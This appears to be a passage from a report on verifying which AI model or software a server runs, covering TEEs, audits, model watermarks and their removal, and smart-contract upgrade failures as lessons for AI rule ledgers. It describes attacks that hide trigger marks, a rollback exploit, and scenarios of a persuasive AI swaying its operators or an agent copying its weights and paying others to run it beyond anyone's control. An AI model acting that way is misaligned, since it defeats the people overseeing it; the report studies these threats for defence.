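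Duddu and He regard TEEs as an efficient way to run language models. Gloria Z expects some loss of speed, because most software for running large models is designed for performance rather than verification, and says many of the verification methods still need testing on the most capable models. Companies have nevertheless found the slowdown small enough to offer TEE-based AI to the public, which nobody has done with the cryptographic alternatives at a similar scale.

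### Proofs without trusted chips

A zero-knowledge proof is cryptographic evidence that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the computation. An operator could use one to prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. The user wouldn't have to trust a chip maker, and a flaw in a processor's TEE wouldn't matter. The user would still need to know which hash to expect, so this method also needs a log or something like it. The proof wouldn't hide the user's message from the operator, who has to read it to compute the answer.

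Speed is the main obstacle to running language models with cryptographic methods. Duddu and He report that these methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, take hundreds of seconds for each token (a word or part of a word). At 100 seconds a token, a 400-token answer would take about 11 hours. That is too slow for a person chatting with an assistant, though an auditor could wait that long for a few selected answers.

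### Running the computation again

A second party could instead repeat the computation and compare the answers. This takes about as much computation as the original run, much less than a cryptographic proof, and an auditor can repeat just a small sample. But the second party needs the same weights and the same input, both of which may be secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the weights or input, and calls this "a tall order".

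The two runs also have to agree exactly, or the auditor can't tell a small act of cheating from a harmless difference. GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so two honest runs can give different results. A system called Verde fixes the order and uses more precise arithmetic, and its developers got identical results from several types of NVIDIA GPU.

A proposal from 2026 would let rival governments repeat each other's computations without sharing a trusted chip. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes these steps:

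1. Simple devices on the network cables hash all the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They can't be reprogrammed, and they send out nothing but hashes.
2. The verifier stores the hashes. The operator keeps the original data, along with a list of what each part is supposed to contain.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed testing area inside its own data centre.
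4. Two computers in the testing area, one trusted by each side, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation. They then check whether it broke the rules, for example by using an unapproved model.
5. If the computers agree, they release a short result. If the operator can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed.

Each government checks the results on its own, so neither has to trust the other's computers. The parts both have to trust are devices such as glass splitters, which copy the light in a fibre-optic cable and contain no electronics that could hide a flaw.

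Random checks can catch repeated cheating even if they cover very little. If the verifier checks a fraction *p* of all computations and *n* of them break the rules, the chance of picking at least one of these is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{n}$$

If 1 per cent is checked, an operator who breaks the rules once has a 1 per cent chance of being picked, but one who breaks them 500 times has a 99.3 per cent chance of being picked at least once. Cankaya argues that this deters any country that needs its cheating to stay secret, provided that the penalty for getting caught is severe enough. Such checks do much less to prevent a single disastrous act. A user also can't rely on them to confirm that a server is safe before sending a message, as they can with a TEE.

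Cankaya's system would suit software that changes often. The operator could patch a model at any time without first getting a new measurement accepted, because the hashes record the traffic whichever version produced it. But repeating an old computation would require the exact software that performed it, so the operator would have to store retired versions, including the flawed ones. Cankaya wants the devices on the cables to be so simple that attackers have almost nothing to exploit and inspectors can easily confirm that they work correctly. Since nobody can reprogram the devices, though, fixing a flaw in one would probably mean replacing it.

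The proposal is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. It needs guards, inspections and tight control of every cable. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10 per cent of what the AI hardware costs, and ideally below 1 per cent. The two governments would also have to agree on what to do when a hash fails to match, because a hardware fault can look the same as an attempt to cheat.

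## The case for watermarks in software and models

Logs and attestations help an operator who wants to show what it is running, but they do little against someone hiding a copied model, because changing a single weight changes the file's hash. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which the makers of a model called Llama3-V released it without acknowledging that it derived from another developer's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They withdrew it after people tested its responses.

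A software watermark is a hidden mark that a maker places in a program or model to recognise copies later, even if the copier denies copying it. Watermarks in AI-generated text or images are a separate subject because they identify the output, not the software.

### Marks in ordinary programs

Programmers were watermarking software long before language models existed. In 1999 the computer scientists Christian Collberg and Clark Thomborson classified these watermarks as static or dynamic.

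A static watermark is part of the program file, and may be a hidden line of text or, more subtly, the order of the functions. If 20 functions work equally well in any order, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, possible orders, which is enough to encode a 61-bit serial number. But someone who copies the program can erase this mark by shuffling the functions, without affecting how the program works.

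A dynamic mark appears only when the program runs on a secret input. In Collberg and Thomborson's scheme, the program responds to that input by building a data structure in memory, and the pattern of links in the structure encodes a number. Rearranging the code in the file leaves the pattern intact. To remove the mark, a copier who doesn't know the input has to find the code that produces it among all the code that builds ordinary data structures.

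### Marks in models

AI models can carry both kinds of mark. A static mark goes in the weights. In a method that Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, the owner chooses a secret table of random numbers *X* and a message made of bits. Each bit *b<sub>j</sub>* depends on a weighted sum of the model's weights *w<sub>i</sub>*:

$$b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i X_{ji} w_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

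Training normally adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. To embed a watermark, the owner adds a small penalty for each bit of a message that the weights encode incorrectly, so training also shifts the weights until they encode the message. Reading the watermark requires the weights, however, and a copier who offers the model only through a website won't hand them over.

A trigger mark avoids this problem. The owner trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, and later puts that question to any service that might be running a copy. The mark is technically a backdoor, like the ones attackers plant. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of backdoors as proof of ownership back to several papers from 2018.

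A model fingerprint, by contrast, relies on features the model already has. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes fingerprints taken from a model's weights, internal activity and answers. One method, TRAP, searches for a text string that makes a particular model reply with a chosen number. Here "fingerprint" covers only features that nobody added, though many papers also use the word for trigger marks.

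Some fingerprint tests compare a service's ordinary answers with those of a reference copy to check whether the same model could plausibly have produced both. A customer with access to the reference copy could use such a test to look for a secretly swapped model without the operator's help, which neither a log nor a TEE allows.

### Lineage and exact versions

Changing one bit of a file changes its hash, so every patch needs a new log entry. A useful watermark has to survive the patch. Suppose a developer releases a marked model and later fine-tunes it to stop it recommending a dangerous drug dose. The new weights have a new hash, but the model should still give the same odd answers to the secret questions. It should also give them after somebody compresses it.

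The mark therefore identifies a model's lineage. It can't show that a version is unaltered, because a model fine-tuned to add a backdoor keeps the same mark. It also can't distinguish the patched version from the flawed one. The developer could add a new trigger to each release, but every later release and any tampered copy would probably inherit it. Researchers have also built fragile marks that break when a model changes, though anyone who has the file can detect a change more reliably with a hash.

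A watermark can help where exact matching fails, as it often does with compressed models. It could still link a compressed file to the original model, but it wouldn't show whether the person who compressed the file had sabotaged it.

### Ten secret questions

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a trigger mark developed at Microsoft. The owner prepares a set *Q* of ten questions, which can be random strings or natural but unusual sentences. The owner also prepares a list *R* of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Absolutely". A hash function decides which answer goes with each question *q<sub>i</sub>*:

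$$\text{position in } R = H(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

The owner trains the model to give these answers. To claim ownership of a suspected copy, the owner asks it all ten questions and needs at least two correct replies.

An unmarked model might also give two correct replies by luck. Russinovich and colleagues assume a chance *p* of 1 in 1,000 for each question, which is higher than they measured in unmarked models. The false-positive rate is then

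$$1 - (1-p)^{10} - 10p(1-p)^{9} \approx 4.48 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about 1 in 22,300. A marked model that answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time will pass in more than 99.99 per cent of tests.

That false-positive rate is fine for testing one suspect model, but an owner who tested 100,000 unrelated models would expect four or five false alarms. Requiring three matches cuts the rate to about 1 in 8.4 million, but also makes a damaged mark easier to miss. If each answer has a 20 per cent chance of surviving, the owner would detect the copy 62 per cent of the time with two matches required, and 32 per cent with three.

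The hash function is meant to prevent false claims. Without it, someone could ask a rival's model ten strange questions, write down the replies and present them as a mark. But the test requires only two of the ten replies to match their assigned answers, so a forger who keeps inventing new sets of questions should find one that passes after about 22,300 attempts, which a computer can easily make. Matching all ten by luck would take about 256<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>24</sup>, attempts. Russinovich and colleagues settle rival claims by asking who can show a mark in the earliest public version, but the forger could search for questions that work on that version too.

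An append-only ledger could fix this. If owners had to log the hash of their question set before releasing a model, any set a forger found later would be dated after the release.

A trigger also stops being useful once the owner has used it in public, because other copiers can block it. In their work on scalable marks, Nasery and colleagues recommend assuming that each trigger works only once. An inclusion proof can be reused because nothing in it needs to stay secret.

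### Fine-tuning, merging and compression

To provide enough fresh triggers, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of them into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, with little loss of quality. They chose sensible but uncommon answers, which the model could learn with less distortion. After they fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, 77 per cent of triggers survived in a model that started with 1,024, and more than 60 per cent in one that started with 8,192.

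Merging averages the weights of two models to combine their abilities. When the same team merged a marked model equally with an unmarked relative, 61 per cent of 1,024 triggers survived. About 11 per cent survived when the marked model made up a fifth of the mixture.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues, in *OML*, a proposal for selling the use of openly distributed models, report a similar fine-tuning test on Mistral-7B:

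| Triggers added | Triggers working after fine-tuning | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98 per cent |
| 256 | 254 | 99 per cent |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70 per cent |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47 per cent |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26 per cent |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14 per cent |

Adding triggers still increased the number that survived, but with sharply diminishing returns.

Compression does less damage. When Russinovich and colleagues stored their marked models' weights as 8-bit numbers, the marks weakened by less than 2.5 per cent in the worst case. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that nearly all of its own marks survived similar compression. After the researchers removed 5 to 20 per cent of the parameters, more than 90 per cent of the marks survived on average.

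Published results for the same scheme can differ widely. Russinovich and colleagues found that their ten-question watermark usually survived fine-tuning, but *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased it entirely. The two teams trained their models differently and used different measures. *KinGuard* counts how many triggers still work, while Russinovich and colleagues count how many rounds of questions an owner needs for a 99 per cent chance of two matches.

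Most of the fine-tuning tests needed six rounds or fewer, but one needed 270. Repeating the questions also gives an unmarked model more chances to match by luck. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each time a question is asked, an unmarked model would pass within six rounds about 0.16 per cent of the time. It would pass within 270 rounds about 72 per cent of the time, so a pass after that many rounds would be almost no evidence that a model is marked.

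Fingerprints vary just as much. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested descendants of Mistral-7B that people had shared online. TRAP scored zero on most of them. The paper's own method scored 0.45 out of 1 on the fine-tuned Tess-3-7B-SFT.

Fingerprints read from a model's weights can survive heavy fine-tuning, but not all methods are equally reliable. *SELF* (2025) reports that a copy of Llama2-7B still had a fingerprint resembling the original's after fine-tuning had badly degraded its performance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that similarity scores from two other weight-based methods dropped substantially on some heavily fine-tuned models, while the method it introduces stayed close to a perfect score.

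In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the best results for a watermark. They trained models to arrange the ideas in their conclusions according to secret templates when answering questions on one subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. The wording can vary. To claim ownership of a copy, the owner asks it 100 ordinary questions on that subject and needs more than 22 matching conclusions. Unmarked models match by accident at most about 3 per cent of the time.

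Sun and colleagues tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and conditions. The mark also passed to a new model trained on the marked model's answers, even though only 5 per cent of those answers concerned the chosen subject. This matters because a model trained that way need not share any weights with the original.

### Copiers who try to hide the mark

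Most of these tests imitate ordinary changes, or attacks by someone with no plan for defeating the mark. Nasery and colleagues tailored attacks to ten schemes, using Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They assumed that the copier has the weights, runs the service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions.

They measured success as the share of secret questions that failed to reveal the mark or fingerprint. It was 100 per cent against eight schemes, including the Microsoft mark, *FPEdit* and the scalable marks that Nasery had helped to invent, and 94 and 65 per cent against the other two. The copied models lost little performance. For one well-known scheme, scores on standard tests fell by less than 5 per cent.

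The most resistant scheme spread a statistical pattern across many answers. Sun and colleagues' mark works on a similar principle, which is encouraging, but they published it a year later, so it was not among the ten schemes.

Even a successful attack may leave the mark in the weights. Nasery and colleagues hid marks from people who could only query the model, so a court that obtained the weights might still find them. For anyone without the weights, a suspected copy that passes a well-calibrated test very probably descends from the marked model, but one that fails may be independent or may have a mark that its operator has hidden.

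### OML, a mark with a blockchain behind it

Carlson's scheme for controlling AI through smart contracts did not specify how a contract would detect a breach. Cheng and colleagues use trigger marks to do this in OML, which stands for "open, monetizable, and loyal". Under OML, people should be able to download a model and run it themselves, while its owner still gets paid and can refuse harmful uses.

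They reject the obvious design, in which the model comes with a program that checks for permission before each answer. A user could simply delete the check. Their first version, OML 1.0, lets the model run without permission and tries to catch people who use it that way:

1. A company that wants to host the model signs a licence and deposits collateral. It receives a copy with its own set of trigger marks.
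2. For each customer's question, the company asks the OML platform for a signed permission, which also records the use for billing.
3. Testers pose as customers and ask the secret questions.
4. If a reply matches the mark and the company has no permission for that question, the platform can take some or all of the collateral.

Smart contracts track who owns each model, record its use and share out the payments. The weights don't have to be on the blockchain, and a company can fine-tune its copy without asking for a new entry.

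If a company gets permission for a fraction α of its questions, and testers use *n* working triggers, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$P = 1 - \alpha^{n}$$

With 1,024 triggers, a company that did not seek permission for 1.4 per cent of questions would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. The formula assumes that every trigger works. An operator who could hide all of them, as Nasery and colleagues did with several schemes, would escape detection no matter how many questions the testers asked.

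Two companies could also compare their copies' answers and refuse any question where the answers differed. Cheng and colleagues counter this by giving some copies overlapping sets of triggers, so that the colluding companies' copies would still agree on some marked answers. This works best against small groups of colluders and requires many triggers.

The collateral deters companies that sign the licence, but a thief who takes the weights has deposited nothing. The mark would at least show whose copy leaked. Customers give up some privacy because the platform records each question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that companies could send requests in batches, with their content hidden. They also concede that OML 1.0 doesn't yet deliver loyalty. An owner can detect unpaid use afterwards, but can't stop someone from asking the model for help with a crime.

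### Ledger entries, TEEs and watermarks compared

The three methods can work together, and each covers something the others leave out. A developer might log each release, run it in a TEE and watermark the weights in case somebody steals them.

| | Ledger entry | TEE | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Did the operator record this exact version, and when? | Which software did this server load? | Does this program or model descend from the marked one? |
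| Secrecy | A hash hides the file's contents, but readers can see that a new version exists | Hides the software and users' data from the server's owner | Hides nothing about the software, and the triggers must stay secret |
| Effect of a patch | New hash and new entry | New measurement, which verifiers must accept | Usually none, though heavy fine-tuning or merging can erase the mark |
| Whom one must trust | Whoever keeps the ledger, unless others check it | The chip maker and anyone who can physically reach the server | The person claiming ownership, unless a dated record shows that the triggers came first |

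## Correcting code that lives on a blockchain

An operator that only logs hashes can replace its software freely, but nobody can edit a smart contract once it is on a blockchain. People have trusted smart contracts with large sums for about a decade and have made some expensive mistakes. Those mistakes are the best available evidence of what might happen if an AI system's rules ran from a ledger.

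### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum in 2016. Investors exchanged ether, Ethereum's currency, for tokens. Sirer (2026) recalls in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* that flaws in the code exposed nearly $200 million. Sirer, then a computer science professor at Cornell, began writing a public warning with two colleagues in May 2016, three weeks before the fund was attacked.

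Sirer compares the main flaw to a cash machine that checks your balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. Sending ether to a contract also runs that contract's code, so the attacker's contract could start a second withdrawal before The DAO had recorded the first. An attacker with 100 ether in the fund could withdraw that amount 20 times, for a total of 2,000 ether.

Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a blog post from the day of the attack, explains that to withdraw their money, investors first had to move it into a "child DAO" for 27 days and then wait another 34 days to turn it back into ether. The child ran the same faulty code, so the attacker could follow them in and drain it too. Replacing the child's code took at least seven days.

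By Sirer's account, the attacker drained ether worth roughly $60 million. The attacker then held about 5 per cent of all ether, and another 10 per cent was at risk. But the stolen ether was also in a child DAO, so the same waiting periods delayed the attacker.

Ethereum's developers used that time to prepare a hard fork, a change to the network that everyone running its software has to accept or reject. Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body could make the decision, and that an online vote would determine whether one of the main programs accepted the fork by default. On 20 July, 33 days after the attack, the fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85 per cent of miners, the people whose computers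 added blocks, joined the new version.

The DAO theft is still on the ledger, although people often say that the fork rewrote Ethereum's history. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official record of the fork, calls it an "irregular state change". The fork moved balances in a way that the normal rules don't allow, but it left the rest of the system unchanged, and nobody repaired The DAO's code.

Opponents pointed out that some of the influential people lobbying for the fork had invested in The DAO. Fortune (2016) reported that some opponents kept the old blockchain running as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still held about 5 per cent of the currency, worth around $7 million that September. Sirer puts Ethereum Classic's value today at far less than 1 per cent of Ethereum's.

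A network can return money a month after a theft, but the same remedy would often come too late for an AI system, because the network can't take back a leaked message or a dangerous medical instruction.

### Parity's frozen wallets

Parity, an Ethereum software company, offered a multi-signature wallet, which is a contract that releases money only when several owners approve. To save space, the wallets kept most of their code in a separate contract they shared, called a library. In July 2017, thieves took about $34 million because anyone could rerun the wallets' set-up function and become the owner.

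Wallets created after 20 July had a different flaw. Nobody had run the set-up function on the new library itself, so anyone could become the library's owner and delete it. According to Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, a GitHub user pointed this out in early August and recommended running the function. That would have closed the hole without changing any code. But Sophos, citing Parity's own review, reports that Parity treated the advice as an enhancement and left it for a regular update.

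On 6 November, a user called devops199 took ownership of the library and deleted it, then reported the problem on GitHub under the heading *anyone can kill your contract*. The deletion froze 513,774.16 ether in 587 wallets. Nobody could move the ether because each wallet permanently pointed to a library that no longer existed.

The dollar value of the frozen ether depends on the date. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss at about $155 million, or roughly $300 per ether. By mid-December 2017 the price had risen, and Hacking Distributed (2017) valued the same ether at $242 million.

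Fortune (2017) reported that, according to researchers, only a hard fork could bring the library back. In December, Parity proposed letting people put new code at the address of a deleted contract. Hacking Distributed urged caution. The general risk is that someone who had relied on a contract staying deleted might find different code in its place. A narrower proposal, *EIP-999*, would have restored only Parity's library, with a patch to stop anyone from claiming or deleting it.

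One supporter of the rescue told CoinDesk, in *The New Last-Ditch Effort to Unfreeze a $260 Million Ethereum Fortune*, that it would be cheap, the owners were clear and the money was definitely stuck. An opponent replied in the online discussion of *EIP-999* that Parity had chosen a permanent link to the library, and that people shouldn't get special treatment for having a lot of money. They also promised to keep an unaltered version of Ethereum running if the rescue went ahead. The rescue never happened, and Wang and colleagues describe the funds as unusable forever.

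Rescuing Parity's users was arguably easier to justify than rescuing The DAO's investors, because no thief had a rival claim to the users' ether. But the 2016 fork for The DAO had involved about 23 times as much ether, and the community had since seen how divisive a fork could be. Anyone who puts an AI's rules on a public blockchain and counts on the network to correct a disaster is relying on a political decision that could go either way.

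### Ways to make a contract replaceable

Developers can avoid needing a fork if they plan for mistakes. Five days after the attack on The DAO, the lawyer and computer scientist Bill Marino argued on Hacking Distributed (2016) that smart contracts should have "escape hatches". Ordinary contract law has had them since the Roman Republic, when a buyer of bad fruit could undo the sale.

The most common escape hatch today is a proxy:

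1. Developers put version 1 of the code on the blockchain as a "logic contract".
2. They add a second contract, the proxy, which holds the users' balances and the address of the logic contract.
3. Users send their requests to the proxy, which looks up the address and applies the code there to its own balances.
4. To fix a flaw, the developers add version 2 at a new address. Whoever controls the proxy replaces the old address with the new one.
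5. The next request runs version 2 on the same balances. Version 1 stays on the blockchain, but the proxy no longer uses it.

A proxy contract runs code stored at another address, so developers can patch it by changing that 20-byte address without editing any deployed code. Parity's wallets also ran code from another contract, but had no way to change the address. Whoever can change the address a proxy uses for its code can make the proxy do anything, including send all its money to a stranger.

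A pause switch is simpler. The contract stores a value that records whether it is paused, and its functions check that value first. Marino thought a switch on The DAO's faulty function could have stopped the theft soon after people noticed it. Pausing doesn't fix the flaw, and honest users can't use the service until somebody does.

Developers can protect the power to pause or upgrade by requiring several signatures, for example from any three of five keyholders. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is

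$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k}\approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12 per cent. The extra signatures also make urgent repairs less certain. If each keyholder has an 80 per cent chance of answering a call at night, there is a 5.8 per cent chance that fewer than three will answer. And thefts may not be independent. Radiant, a lending service, required several signatures, but in October 2024 attackers stole enough keys to take about $58 million.

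### How many contracts can change, and who changes them

Most smart contracts can't be upgraded. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi et al., 2025) found that 14.2 per cent of the 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum by September 2022 were proxies. But 99.56 per cent of these had only ever used one logic contract, and many have no means of switching to another. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) put upgradeable proxies at 3 per cent of 44 million contracts. Such counts depend heavily on the method. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) reports that about 70 per cent of the contracts first flagged as upgradeable proxies were false positives.

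Few owners of upgradeable contracts ever upgrade them. Wang and colleagues found 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and another large blockchain, BSC, and about 10 per cent had ever changed. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 proxies, or 1.8 per cent, had changed. The samples probably explain part of the gap, since Wang and colleagues first excluded contracts that had only ever borrowed code from one other contract. Upgrades may still be important despite these low rates, because most proxies see little use and may not be worth repairing.

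Control over upgrades is often weak. Wang and colleagues found that 19,619 of 42,057 contracts that follow the most popular proxy standard had not set the separate administrator address that the standard provides. Developers often used one account both to run the business and to approve upgrades, so a thief who stole its key would get both powers. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) also identified 334 contracts that different owners had upgraded at different times, so a user who trusted the first owner might know nothing about the next.

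Wang and colleagues also collected 37 incidents in which upgrades, or the mechanisms for making them, caused harm. Together, these incidents involved more than $400 million, including money that was only frozen.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code added in an upgrade | 14 | Radiant lost about $58 million |
| A new flaw introduced by an upgrade | 12 | One wrong character in SafeMoon's code let everyone except authorised users create tokens |
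| Old and new parts that didn't fit together | 7 | An upgrade at Aave, a lending service, froze about $110 million for a week |
| Faulty set-up | 4 | Parity's deleted library |

Most of the malicious upgrades followed the theft of keys. Two, at Meerkat Finance and OCASH, were "rug pulls", in which a project's own team takes the money. Two others, at Atlantis Loans and Curio, went through a vote, so voting on upgrades doesn't always keep attackers out.

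Thirty-seven incidents is a small number compared with the 83,085 upgraded contracts that Wang and colleagues found, although the databases they used may have missed small losses. They didn't count the thefts that upgrades prevented, so their figures can't show whether upgradeable contracts are safer overall. The figures show that an upgrade key is worth stealing and that a repair can introduce a new flaw.

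### A 48-hour delay

Many people's first answer to malicious upgrades is a time delay, often called a timelock. The keyholders announce an upgrade on the blockchain, and the contract won't apply it until a fixed period has passed. Here is what could happen with a delay of 48 hours:

| Time | A thief with stolen keys | Engineers fixing a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | Schedules an upgrade that would take all the deposits | Schedule a corrected version |
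| Monday, 12:00 | A researcher reads the new code and warns users | An attacker compares the two versions and finds the flaw |
| Until Wednesday, 9:00 | Users withdraw, or the remaining keyholders cancel the upgrade | The attacker can use the flaw at any time |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The upgrade takes whatever is left | The fix takes effect |

Ethereum adds about 14,400 blocks in 48 hours, and an attacker may need only one of them. Suppose attackers take *m* hours on average to work out a flaw from the published fix, and are equally likely to succeed in any hour. The chance that they succeed before a delay of *d* hours ends is

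$$P = 1 - e^{-d/m}$$

The chance is 18 per cent if they need ten days on average, and 86 per cent if they need one. Sirer expects AI to find flaws faster than people can fix them, which would make delays more dangerous.

Announcing only the hash on Monday and publishing the code on Wednesday would hide the flaw from attackers, but would also let a thief hide a malicious upgrade from users.

A better arrangement lets keyholders pause the contract immediately but makes them wait to change it. The engineers would pause it on Monday and install the fix on Wednesday, leaving it out of service for two days. It isn't obvious whether users should be able to withdraw during a pause. If they can, attackers can still exploit a flaw in the withdrawal function, as they could have in The DAO. If they can't, a thief who holds both the pause key and the upgrade key can trap everyone until the malicious upgrade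 takes effect. Different people should therefore hold the two keys, and a pause should end automatically unless others renew it.

A delay also works only if people notice the announcement. Wang and colleagues found that the main websites for inspecting contracts failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts, or 77 per cent. Some contracts misled these sites by storing a decoy address in the standard place and the real one elsewhere.

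Many of the people put at risk by AI software can't withdraw from it. If a ledger held the driving rules for a fleet of cars, passengers who disliked a new rule could stop using the cars during the two-day delay before it took effect, but pedestrians would still have to cross the road in front of them. If the existing rules had a known flaw, the whole fleet would have to either keep driving dangerously or stay parked until the delay ended.

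### Rules that nobody can change

The argument for making an AI's rules permanent is that any method of correcting them could also be used to corrupt them. A company might relax a safety rule to win customers, or a thief might steal the keys, as happened in most of the malicious upgrades. A persuasive AI might also talk its operators into a change.

If the code can't be changed, its programmers have to get the rules right the first time. The DAO's programmers failed to do this even though the designer of their programming language reviewed the code. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* noted that nobody had written a separate description of what the fund was supposed to do, so it was hard to say that the attacker had broken a rule. The attacker had used something that the code allowed and its programmers had missed. An AI that followed the letter of a badly written rule would be in much the same position,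 and people agree far less about human values than about how a withdrawal should work.

Carlson's definition of morality, which treats any voluntary exchange as moral, could cause harm if it were permanently recorded on a blockchain. If a highly persuasive AI began talking pensioners into signing over their homes, the rule would still classify each sale as moral, even after families complained.

Permanence protects bad rules as well as good ones, so the value of making a rule permanent depends on how confident its authors can be that it is right. The history of smart contracts suggests that they should not be very confident. SafeMoon's programmers got one character wrong in a rule about who could create tokens, and a rule about how an AI should treat people would be much harder to write and test.

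### Who may change each part, and how fast

Carlson wants only some things to be permanent. The second axiom in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* is that nobody should be able to alter or delete the stored ethics. But Carlson also proposes putting the Asilomar AI Principles on a ledger in a form that their signatories could amend by consensus, and suggests separate permissions for using and modifying code modules. Each generation of AI would pass an improved version of its values to the next, because nobody can foresee how AI might outgrow the original axioms.

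These passages are easiest to reconcile if "cannot be altered" means nobody can alter the ethics alone or in secret. On that reading, Carlson and the critics of permanent rules agree that some people must be able to make changes. They still have to decide who can change each part, and how quickly.

Carlson doesn't say how many of the 1,273 signatories make a consensus for an amendment. If it took two-thirds, as a licence might, 425 people could block a correction. A unanimous vote would be almost hopeless. Even if each signatory independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of replying and agreeing, an amendment would pass only 28 per cent of the time:

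$$0.999^{1273} \approx 0.28$$

That may be acceptable for founding principles, but not for a faulty filter that has started blocking requests for emergency help. A sensible scheme would set different rules for different changes, perhaps like this:

| Change | Who could approve it | When it would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a component | Any one of several safety officers | At once, but only for three days unless others agree to extend it |
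| Fix a program or filter | Three of five engineers | At once, with an outside review afterwards |
| Relax a safety rule | Two-thirds of the signatories | After 30 days' public notice |
| Change who can approve any of these | A larger majority | After 90 days' public notice |

This makes it quick to stop a system and slow to loosen its limits. Someone also has to classify each change, which can be difficult. A stricter filter on drug advice might protect some users and leave others without help during an overdose. An engineer could also hide a relaxed rule inside an urgent fix. When Ankr, a cryptocurrency company, upgraded a contract in December 2022, the new version lacked the check on who could create tokens. Someone exploited this immediately, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the change may have been deliberate.

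Fixing one component can also break others that depend on it, as Aave's upgrade did when it removed a function that other contracts still used. Carlson's components would check one another through contracts before running, so a change to one could shut down many others. Engineers would have to test the components together before an urgent fix, or keep the old functions available.

### Agents that nobody can stop

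All these arrangements depend on somebody holding a key. But developers can deploy a contract that has no owner, no pause switch and no upgrade mechanism on a public blockchain. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralisation and cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents or rogue smart contracts". They don't claim to know how likely this is, and they call for research into which threats are realistic and which countermeasures would work.

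The danger comes from the same features that make a blockchain a reliable record. Anyone can open an account and send money without giving a name, and payments cannot be reversed. The network is meant to keep running if some of its maintainers are hostile. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade.

An AI model is far too large to run on a blockchain, so even an agent with its own money would need ordinary computers, whose owners could switch it off. But if the agent had copied its weights elsewhere, it could pay another company to run them. No bank could freeze its account, and a contract that nobody controlled could keep sending it money.

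Marino suggested in 2016 that Ethereum's overseers might consider a way to delete any harmful contract, even one written without an off switch. Whoever held that power could also delete the contracts that restrain an AI, so thieves and governments would both want it. Without it, people would need another hard fork to stop a rogue contract, and would have to persuade most of the network to join.

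## Withdrawing a flawed version from a permanent log

When a ledger holds only hashes, an operator can release a fix without asking anyone to fork a network. Withdrawing the old version is harder, because its entry stays in the log as evidence that the version is genuine.

Google's public log of Android system apps contains a test entry, number 39, that someone added by mistake. Google can't delete it, and presents this as proof that nobody could hide a malicious entry either. Unlike this harmless test entry, an entry for software with a security hole can do a lot of harm if users' devices accept every version in the log.

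In the simplest design, a phone accepts a program with hash *m* at time *t* if *m* is in the set of logged hashes, *L<sub>t</sub>*:

$$\text{accept } m \iff m \in L_t, \qquad \text{where } L_t \subseteq L_{t+1}$$

Because the log only grows, a hash that passes the check today will always pass it. To withdraw a version, designers have to add a condition that the version can later fail.

### The rollback that Trail of Bits described

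When Hess and colleagues audited Meta's Private Processing in early 2025, phones checked that a server's image was in the log but ignored the date on the proof. The auditors described how an insider could exploit this. Suppose independent researchers discover that attackers can extract users' data from one version of the image, and publish the details. Meta patches the image and logs the new version. A malicious engineer at Meta could later start a server with the old image, send users' requests to it and extract their data through the published flaw. Phones would accept the server because its attestation is genuine and the old image's hash is still in the log. People watching the log would notice nothing, because the engineer adds no new entry.

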